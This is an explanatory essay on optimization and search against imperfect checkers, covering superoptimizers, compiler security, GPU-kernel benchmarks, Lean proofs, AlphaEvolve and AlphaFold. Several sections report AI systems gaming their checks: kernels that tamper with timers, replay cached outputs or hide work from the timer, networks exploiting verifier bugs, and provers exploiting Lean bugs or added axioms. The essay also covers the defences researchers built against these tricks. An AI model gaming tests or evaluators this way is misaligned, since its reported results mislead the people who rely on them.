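The proxy caused trouble on three benchmarks. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two. The correct result has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets all but one bit right on every test. Starting from random code, STOKE never found a correct version, though it could still improve the existing one. The always-zero program scores well under the proxy's partial credit, but STOKE could not output it because it fails every test. The flawed proxy wasted some search time but did not affect correctness.

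### When the checker is wrong

Without the final proof, only tests check whether a superoptimizer's output is correct. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes a language model trained to rewrite machine code. Its programs ran 1.46 times as fast as gcc's on average, and 95.0% passed their tests. That is impressive for a language model, but nobody would accept a compiler that broke one program in twenty, and the programs that passed could still be wrong.

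A formal verifier can approve incorrect code if its model of the processor is wrong. In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on functions from open-source projects and accepted a rewrite only if it passed a set of tests and two formal verifiers. The networks exploited gaps in the tests and errors in the verifiers' processor models, so the researchers checked the reported improvements by hand. Their best method had appeared to beat gcc on 8.3% of the test functions, but the figure fell to 5.9% after the manual check, so nearly three in ten of the "verified" improvements were wrong.

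One of the functions checks whether a line of email consists of a full stop followed by a line break, which marks the end of a message. The network's version compares the first character with a full stop but always returns zero, because the network deleted the rest of the code. Both verifiers wrongly certified this version as equivalent to the original. When the researchers also removed the leftover jump instruction, both verifiers correctly rejected it, so the error was in how the verifiers handled jumps.

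A second learning method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, scored 0.9% both before and after the manual check. It found few real improvements and learned no exploits. This matches the prediction by Krakovna and colleagues that a better learner finds more real improvements and more exploits.

One remedy is to give the two jobs to different checkers. Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client*, used a limited check to guide the search and a fully sound one to decide what to accept. (A verifier from later work by Churchill's group was one of the two that Shypula's networks fooled. A sound method can still have a bug in its code.)

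Another approach is to have compiler engineers decide which of the search's results go into the product. *Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes a superoptimizer that uses a solver to prove each rewrite correct and then suggests it to developers. Developers of Microsoft's C++ compiler and of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project, have implemented some of its suggestions by hand. When run automatically on LLVM's own code, the tool made the resulting compiler 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, and the researchers did not know why. Although every rewrite was proved correct, the cost function left out something users care about.

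### AlphaDev

DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method to sorting, one of the most heavily used operations in computing. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing machine code as a one-player game. A position consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after running it on a set of test inputs. Each move adds one instruction. The player, AlphaDev, receives a reward for correct outputs and for speed.

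The researchers scored the speed of code without branches by its number of instructions, which tracks running time closely. Instruction count is a poor proxy for the running time of programs with branches, so they timed those on real machines. They used the fifth percentile of the measurements because interference from other processes nearly always slows a program down.

AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human routine. It matched the human record of 28 instructions for four numbers and reduced the record for five from 46 to 42. A brute-force search through roughly 10³² programs later proved that 17 is the minimum for three numbers.

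The saved instruction comes from a step that needs the smallest of three values, *A*, *B* and *C*. An earlier step has already ensured that *B* ≤ *C*, so AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of *A* and *B*, which would be a bug without that earlier step.

The researchers translated the routines for three, four and five elements into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's standard C++ library, which adopted them after review. The new code was up to 70% faster on sequences of five elements but only about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000, since a long sort uses the short routines only on small pieces of the list. For five elements, they submitted a 43-instruction version instead of the record 42-instruction one because its C++ translation ran faster. These were the first changes to that part of the library in over a decade, and the researchers estimate that computers call the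 routines trillions of times a day.

Tests alone can prove a routine like this correct. Counting ties, three numbers can stand in only 13 different orders:

- six in which all three differ;
- six in which exactly two are equal (three possible pairs, with the third number either above or below them);
- one in which all three are equal.

If a routine only compares and moves values, its moves depend only on the results of the comparisons. The inputs (3, 1, 2) and (900, −5, 40) give the same result for every comparison, so the routine makes the same moves on both, and if it sorts one it sorts the other. Three elements can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, so 13 tests cover every possible three-element input. Four elements need 75 tests and five need 541. Ties need their own tests because a routine with one rule for *x* < *y* and another for *y* < *x* may mishandle equal values.

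The proof also depends on limiting what a routine can do. Suppose a routine could write constants, and the only tests were the six arrangements of 1, 2 and 3. Then "write 1, 2, 3" would pass every test and be shorter than any real sorting routine.

AlphaDev also produced a decoder for a compact number format that Google uses to store data, and it ran about three times as fast as the human-written version. The researchers checked it on 80 inputs that cover common uses. Because a decoder does arithmetic on its input, reasoning about orderings can't show that it is also correct on other inputs.

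### Correct and insecure

A compiler can meet an exact specification and still defeat the programmer's purpose. Suppose a program reads a password, checks it, and then overwrites it with zeros so that an intruder cannot find it in memory. Because the program never reads those zeros, the compiler treats the overwrite as a *dead store*, a write with no effect on the result, and deletes it. The faster program gives the same output for every input, so it is correct by the C standard, but the password stays in memory. Secrecy corresponds to *b* in the ten-units example because the objective omits it and preserving it takes extra instructions.

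D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), show that several standard optimizations can violate a security guarantee in the source code even though they have been formally proved correct. Their cases include secrets left in memory, side channels (such as running times that depend on a secret key) and undefined behaviour.

Undefined behaviour is anything for which the language standard sets no requirements. In C, it includes overflow when adding two signed integers, where the sum is too large to store. A compiler may assume that this never happens. Suppose a programmer writes "if *x* + 100 < *x*, stop" to catch an overflow. Without overflow, *x* + 100 is never less than *x*, so the compiler can delete the check. Real inputs can still cause an overflow, which the program will no longer catch.

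Compilers remove checks for null pointers by similar reasoning. At the 2020 Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, contestants used one such deletion to escape the Chrome browser's sandbox, which is supposed to contain malicious code. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists many other bugs of this kind. These bugs are the closest thing to a specification disaster in the history of compilers, and they came from ordinary rewrites of code rather than a powerful search.

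People disagree about who is at fault. According to *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language specification strictly and understand all its assumptions, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure. Both positions are reasonable, which is part of why the problem has lasted so long.

It is harder for a compiler to check that an optimization preserves secrecy than to check that it preserves output. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) prove that a program can check fairly quickly (in polynomial time) whether removing a dead store preserves a program's output. Checking whether the removal creates a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, which means no efficient method is known, and no algorithm can always decide it for programs in general. They offer a cautious approximation that keeps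 any store it cannot show to be safe to remove. The 2023 C standard added a simpler remedy, a memory-wiping function that compilers are supposed to leave alone, but this only helps programmers who know they need it.

### GPU kernels that game their benchmarks

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and much of the cost of running AI models depends on how fast their kernels are. Proving that two kernels are equivalent is difficult, partly because computers round fractional numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so a correct, faster kernel may not produce exactly the same output as the original. Evaluators usually run both kernels on sample inputs and accept small differences in the outputs.

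In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company said these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code in PyTorch, the usual software for building neural networks. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Hackster, 2025) quotes Sakana's admission that the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the correctness check.

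*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how one memory exploit works. The evaluator runs the original kernel, then frees the memory that holds the kernel's output. The new kernel requests output memory without clearing it and may get the same block, with the right answers still inside. It can then pass the check without computing all of them. The fix is to keep the original output in memory until the comparison is over, so the new kernel cannot get that block.

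*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its evaluators flagged and rejected 589 kernels submitted by AI agents, 14.5% of the total, for gaming the benchmark. Most of these used one of the four most common methods.

| Method | How it raises the score | Kernels | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with shorter numbers, then converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | Replaces the timing function with one that reports shorter times | 134 | 3.3% |
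| Hidden stream | Moves the work to a queue that the timer does not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached output | Saves the answers during the correctness check and replays them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The 14.5% includes only the cases the evaluators caught, and it combines different kinds of offence. Replacing the timer is clearly tampering, similar to what coding agents do to software tests. Lowering precision is often a legitimate engineering choice, but it counts as gaming here because the task called for full precision.

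*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such problems distort a well-known benchmark of 250 kernel-writing tasks. The original tests used only inputs between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and returned it unchanged, which is correct for every positive number, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speed-up. This cheat was also the shortest program, whereas Massalin's tests had made cheating programs longer than honest ones.

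The scoring rule made this worse. For each task, the benchmark kept the fastest passing attempt out of five, so one undetected cheat would displace every legitimate kernel for that task.

Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with the same inputs negated, tripled or divided by 100. They also corrected the original benchmark's comparison, which had timed PyTorch without a standard setting that greatly speeds up matrix multiplication with little loss of accuracy. With both changes, the average speed-up for GPT-5.5, the best of seven models they tested in May 2026, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

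Most of that fall came from correcting a baseline that humans had made too easy to beat, rather than from catching cheating. The hidden tests affected 11.6% of the tasks. On tasks of middle difficulty, the fairer baseline cut GPT-5.5's score by 47%, and the hidden tests cut it by a further 3%. On the simplest tasks, the hidden tests cut it by 15%.

Models also game their reward while learning to write kernels. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of gaming observed during reinforcement learning. Some kernels called the existing PyTorch routine. Others called it and then added zeros or multiplied by one, so that the code appeared to contain a new kernel. The researchers responded by adding automatic code analysis and a second language model as a judge.

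By the summer of 2026 researchers were building such defences into their evaluators from the start. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips, includes them in its specification rather than adding them after suspicious results appear. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* tells its agents to optimize honestly but doesn't treat those instructions as enforcement. Its evaluator rejects any kernel that modifies the timing or checking code.

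*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further by running each kernel inside a complete AI framework, with the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. This also defeats the hidden stream, in which a simpler timer stops while the real computation is still running and the answers arrive just before the correctness check. Separate processes do not catch a kernel that is correct only on expected inputs. To catch one, evaluators still have to choose unexpected inputs, and the four kinds that Zhang and colleagues chose are now public.

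## Formal proof and mathematical search

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas tests of a GPU kernel cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A computer can also check each step of a proof. Making a search for proofs more powerful therefore does not make its results less reliable, provided that people have given it the right theorem and the checker works.

### How Lean checks a proof

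Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software.

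Lean treats the statement of a theorem separately from its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will therefore reject any attempted proof.

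To prove a statement, the user gives Lean a series of commands called *tactics*, which replace the current goal with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*. The induction tactic replaces it with two goals: the formula holds for 0, and if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. When no goals remain, Lean has assembled a *proof term*, a record of the whole argument in basic logical steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks this record and accepts it only if every step is valid.

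Nobody has to trust whatever produced the proof term. A tactic may have bugs and a language model may write nonsense, but a sound kernel rejects every invalid proof, however long the search runs. With an ordinary test, each extra candidate is another chance for a bad one to get through. If a test wrongly passes one bad candidate in a million, a search through a billion bad candidates will find about a thousand that pass.

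### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature*. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs a large supply of different problems to practise on. Training goes roughly like this:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean. About one million problems became about 80 million formal statements.
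2. AlphaProof picks a statement and tries to prove either it or its negation. The goals still to be met play the part of the board position, and each move is a tactic. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.
3. A tree search explores the promising tactics. If a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof has to prove them all, so that branch is only as good as its hardest part.
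4. Lean checks any finished proof or disproof. The network trains on the successes and then attempts harder statements.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the translator had a success rate of 60% on first attempts. Its mistakes did little harm during training because a mistranslated problem is usually still a legitimate problem, and if the mistake makes the problem false, the network can learn from the disproof.

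People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand because a mistranslation would have mattered. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. On difficult problems, it also generated many variants and trained on them while working on the original. In July, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved a fourth problem. Nature Asia (2025) puts their combined score at the level of a silver medallist. The comparison slightly favors the systems, because contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

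### The proofs of 2026

Two years later, AI systems were proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's warning that some results without a formal proof "could have issues". A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

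On November 24, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges needed to travel between its two most distant corners, which is 3 for a cube. Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most *n* − *d*, where *n* is the number of sides and *d* the number of dimensions (for the cube, 6 − 3 = 3). Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, which left the weaker conjecture that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*. The question matters for optimization because the simplex method, a standard way to solve problems with linear constraints, moves along the edges of a polytope.

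Kalai ran an open collaboration on the conjecture in 2010 that did not settle it, as he recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). OpenAI's disproof shows that no polynomial bound holds. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Nobody could have confirmed it by building an example, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a figure she got from an AI.

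OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory needed more human checking. The physics blog 4gravitons recounts in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) that Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. Physicists use it to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure theory, without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, spent part of November comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones.

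In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid. It is harder to tell whether the proof establishes the announced theorem. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

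### Proofs of the wrong theorem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 and wrote the proof in Lean.

The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain bases, using each entry in the list of powers at most once. In one case the bases are 3, 4 and 7, and the list starts with a 1 for each base: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The answer in this case is yes, because each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, so the possible sums never leave a gap. For instance, the entries before 16 give every sum from 0 to 26, and including 16 extends that range to 42. The harder version leaves out the 1s and possibly other small powers, and then this argument fails.

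Aristotle had solved the easier version. In a comment quoted on Hacker News, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. Nobody had noticed that without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result.

Mathematicians identified the mismatch within hours. Within an hour of the first post in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to check the statement. About two and a half hours later, Bloom explained which version the AI had solved. He speculated that Erdős had meant the hard version and miswrote it. Aristotle had proved exactly what it was given, so the flaw was in the specification. It did no harm because experts could read both the statement and the proof in minutes.

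People can also repair a statement before the search begins. Tao discusses another Erdős problem, number 728, that Erdős misformulated. Mathematicians reconstructed the question he had probably intended, and AI tools solved that version a few months later.

The statement is much harder to read when it depends on a long chain of definitions. At the time of Xena's post, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state that theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

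The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If a mistake in a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject every proof. But a definition that was too loose could let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

Some formal proofs are not meant to cover a paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the principal theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

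A written proof can contain errors even when its formal version is correct. OpenAI also announced a Lean-certified proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty or ambiguous step with a different one that works. Lean's check still establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which limits automatic translation in general but doesn't stop an expert from checking a particular statement.

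### Bugs in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which mathematicians expect to be true, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no gaps that Lean could detect, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid.

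In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data-type definitions. Anyone who put an invalid expression there could prove a contradiction, and from it any statement. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a reduced version of the proof.

Lean users who worry about kernel bugs can recheck a proof with an independent kernel. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. His proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel didn't inspect and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

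Other people were finding bugs with AI at about the same time. Release notes from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a different kernel bug, fixed on July 22. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of those. The security firm Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The fault made Lean display blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem.

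In all these cases people were looking for bugs or testing code. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request. An earlier case comes close. In 2025 the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, exploited an interface bug that hid an error, so some invalid proofs looked complete. The training rewarded whatever the software reported as a success, but in that version of Lean a reported success did not always mean that the kernel had accepted the proof.

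A prover can also cheat without any bug by adding an *axiom*, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line. Rute (2025) warned about added axioms in advice for people writing proofs with AI. Lean's developers provide a tool called Comparator for this problem. As Lean's documentation for it shows, the person checking the proof supplies the theorem statement in one file and a list of permitted axioms, and the prover's work goes in another file. The prover therefore can't change the statement or add assumptions. (Comparator offered no protection against the Collatz bug, according to Lean's release notes, because the kernel itself was at fault.)

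*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a more ambitious response, in which Lean comes with four kernels besides the official one and a single command checks a proof with all of them. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude models wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction as long as standard assumptions about set theory are consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. This check is useful even though it relies on the official kernel, because an error in con-leche's checking method could remain only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted the proof about con-leche.

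A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche malfunction, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same method. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche.

### Search scored by numbers

In formal proof search, the kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. Many mathematical problems instead ask for the best possible object, such as the densest arrangement of some shapes, and a program can score each attempt. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses such scores to guide its search. A language model proposes changes to programs, evaluation code scores what the programs produce, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano,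 Tao and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

Tao wrote in a blog post about the paper that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the scoring code. In one problem, the researchers wanted a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at exactly the same distance from it. Their code accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place. If four points lie within a trillionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any fifth point differ by at most a trillionth. Those distances pass a test with a tolerance of a billionth even though they aren't equal, so the polygon doesn't help answer the original question.

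The moving sofa problem, which asks for the shape of largest area that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide, had a different loophole. A program can describe the sofa's path as a series of positions, but if the evaluator checks only those positions, the sofa may pass through a wall between them. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement.

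They also made the scoring code for other problems stricter. They used exact arithmetic where they could, to avoid rounding. Elsewhere they used interval arithmetic, which replaces each uncertain number with a range that must contain the true value, and they scored each candidate by the worst case in that range. For example, if a problem requires a length of at least 1 and the computed range is 0.999 to 1.001, worst-case scoring rejects the candidate. The search may lose some good candidates this way, but rounding errors can no longer raise a candidate's score.

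Tao noted that designing a verifier without such loopholes took real human effort. The problems were as precise as anything in Lean, and the loopholes came from the code that approximated them. The team could sometimes remove the approximation. When AlphaEvolve found a pattern that seemed to work for every size of a problem, they could use a language model to find a proof and then AlphaProof to write it in Lean.

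### Importance, clarity and credit

A formal proof can be correct and still matter to few people. Bloom pointed out that problem 124 had been open for nearly 30 years mainly because few people had seriously tried it. According to Huiberts, even the Hirsch result, which settles a question many experts cared about, has limited practical relevance. Versions of the simplex method used in practice rely on tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover, such as slightly changing the constraints, and her earlier work had shown that some methods of this kind run in polynomial time.

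A proof also doesn't have to explain anything to pass a formal check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematical library. When Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena post to look at it, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it. Formal proofs don't have to be this long, though, and formal checking can also help people understand a proof. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified a proof that its own author, Peter Scholze, still had doubts about. The team did this without fully understanding the proof, using Lean as a guide.

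The most heated arguments have been about credit. Douglas and colleagues accepted the Yang–Mills proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it depends on. In the Navier–Stokes case, Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had been using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Lean can't help settle the dispute, because a proof term contains no record of where its ideas came from.

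## AlphaFold

Lean can check a proof automatically, but to check a predicted protein structure, somebody has to determine the real structure by experiment, which can take years, and compare the two. DeepMind's AlphaFold did extremely well in such comparisons, and biologists now use it routinely. It was much less trustworthy when designers searched for new proteins that it would score highly.

### What AlphaFold 2 learned

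A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that usually folds into a particular shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which takes a protein's sequence of residues and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens. It also uses the sequences of related proteins and, when they are known, the structures of a few of them. Related sequences help because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. For example, if a mutation makes one residue larger, a mutation that makes its neighbor smaller may keep the protein stable.

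During training, a loss function compares each prediction with an experimental structure from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of solved structures. Every residue has a *frame*, meaning its position and orientation in space. For each frame *k*, the calculation lines up the predicted frame with the true one and measures *d*ₖᵢ, the distance between the predicted and true positions of each atom *i*. The main loss, *frame-aligned point error* (FAPE), is proportional to the average of these distances, with a cap *c* on each:

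FAPE ∝ (1/*KN*) Σₖ Σᵢ min(*d*ₖᵢ, *c*)

Here *K* is the number of frames and *N* the number of atoms. Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and AlphaFold gets both halves exactly right but bends the hinge wrongly. When a frame from one half is lined up, the atoms in that half match and those in the other half are out of place. Half the distances are therefore zero, and the average can't exceed *c*/2, so the loss gives credit for correct local structure. It also penalizes a mirror-image protein, which a comparison of the distances within each structure would miss.

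AlphaFold moves the residues independently, so the chain can break while the network builds a structure. In the last stage of training, DeepMind added a penalty for physically impossible results, such as stretched bonds and overlapping atoms. A separate physics program fixes any remaining errors of this kind, which makes the structures more plausible but no more accurate by the standard measures.

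AlphaFold also estimates the accuracy of its own predictions, with a pLDDT score from 0 to 100 for the structure around each residue and a pTM score for the overall shape. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.76 with measured accuracy.

The best evidence for AlphaFold 2 comes from CASP14, the 2020 round of a test that takes place every two years. The organizers use newly solved structures that nobody has published, so entrants can't look up the answers or train on them. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. Counting all atoms, the figures were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. (These errors leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each structure, so they say little about worst-case performance.)

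### A search that ends before anyone uses the result

An optimizer produced AlphaFold by searching for network weights that gave a low loss, using about 10 million training samples. The finished network computes a structure from its input, refines it over several passes, and stops. It takes no actions, and its output can't change the experimentally determined structure. During training, the practical way to get a low loss was to predict structures close to the real ones.

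DeepMind did use a proxy in one place. An early version of AlphaFold predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure, and the final version drew 75% of its training examples from those predictions. This training risked reinforcing the early version's mistakes, but Jumper and colleagues could test the final network against experimental structures, and they confirmed that the predictions had made it considerably more accurate.

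The objective still differs slightly from what biologists want. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. For a stable protein, that structure is nearly always the right answer. But the PDB contains very little about proteins that fail to fold, and a single entry shows only one of the shapes a protein may take.

### Disorder, mutations and second shapes

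Some stretches of protein are disordered, with no fixed shape. AlphaFold gives them coordinates anyway, though a low confidence score (pLDDT) helps users recognize them. AlphaFold 2 is also substantially less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences available.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how proteins bind DNA and small molecules, but it still depends heavily on related sequences. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) ran it on 400 proteins with and without these sequences. The mean TM-score fell from 0.94 with them to 0.54 without them. TM-score measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually indicates the correct overall fold.

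This dependence may explain a stranger result. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (June 2026), Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick deliberately damaged the sequences of 200 proteins. They replaced 5% to 70% of the residues with the most disruptive substitutes they could choose, such as large water-attracting residues in place of small water-repelling ones, and concentrated on the middle of the chain. They then compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each altered sequence with its prediction for the original.

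Single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold on average even with 40% of their residues changed. With 20% changed, AlphaFold 3's mean confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a trustworthy prediction. ESMFold, a predictor that doesn't use related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer residue changes, although it is less accurate on ordinary proteins.

Nobody made the damaged proteins in a laboratory, so some might fold as predicted, though this is unlikely for most proteins with damaging mutations in 40% of their residues. The team also tested 15 proteins that can switch between different folds, mutating regions that earlier experiments had linked to switching. AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original fold.

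AlphaFold 3 is also weak at choosing among several predictions for the same protein. It normally produces five candidates and ranks them by confidence, but on proteins unlike its training data it put the most accurate one first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The mistake usually makes little difference, lowering the TM-score by about 0.01 on average, because the five candidates tend to be similar. Feldman and colleagues still consider AlphaFold 3 remarkably accurate for stable natural proteins.

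### Binding sites and drug-like molecules

Drug designers want to know where a small molecule, or *ligand*, will sit on a protein. *Co-folding* models predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of the experimental position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions depend on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They began with ATP, which carries energy in cells, bound to the protein CDK2. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 Å of its experimental position. The researchers then replaced every residue in the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the positive charges that had held the negatively charged ATP. AlphaFold 3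 and three rival models still placed ATP in the site.

Next they filled the site with phenylalanine, a bulky residue that should have forced ATP out. The predictions changed somewhat but still favoured the original pocket, and in several of them atoms overlapped. All four models had been trained on the CDK2 structure. Three of them behaved the same way on another protein, MEK1, whose structure was not in their training data.

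The team repeated the tests with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Whichever change they made to the binding site, more than half of the ligands AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed where they were. Models did better when the researchers altered the ligand instead. As they blocked a sugar's hydrogen-bonding groups one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket, while a rival model, Chai-1, moved it out at the first change.

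These were artificial proteins that no drug company would study. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test closer to practice. The test drew on 551 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The structures postdated the models' training data, and 489 were clear enough to use.

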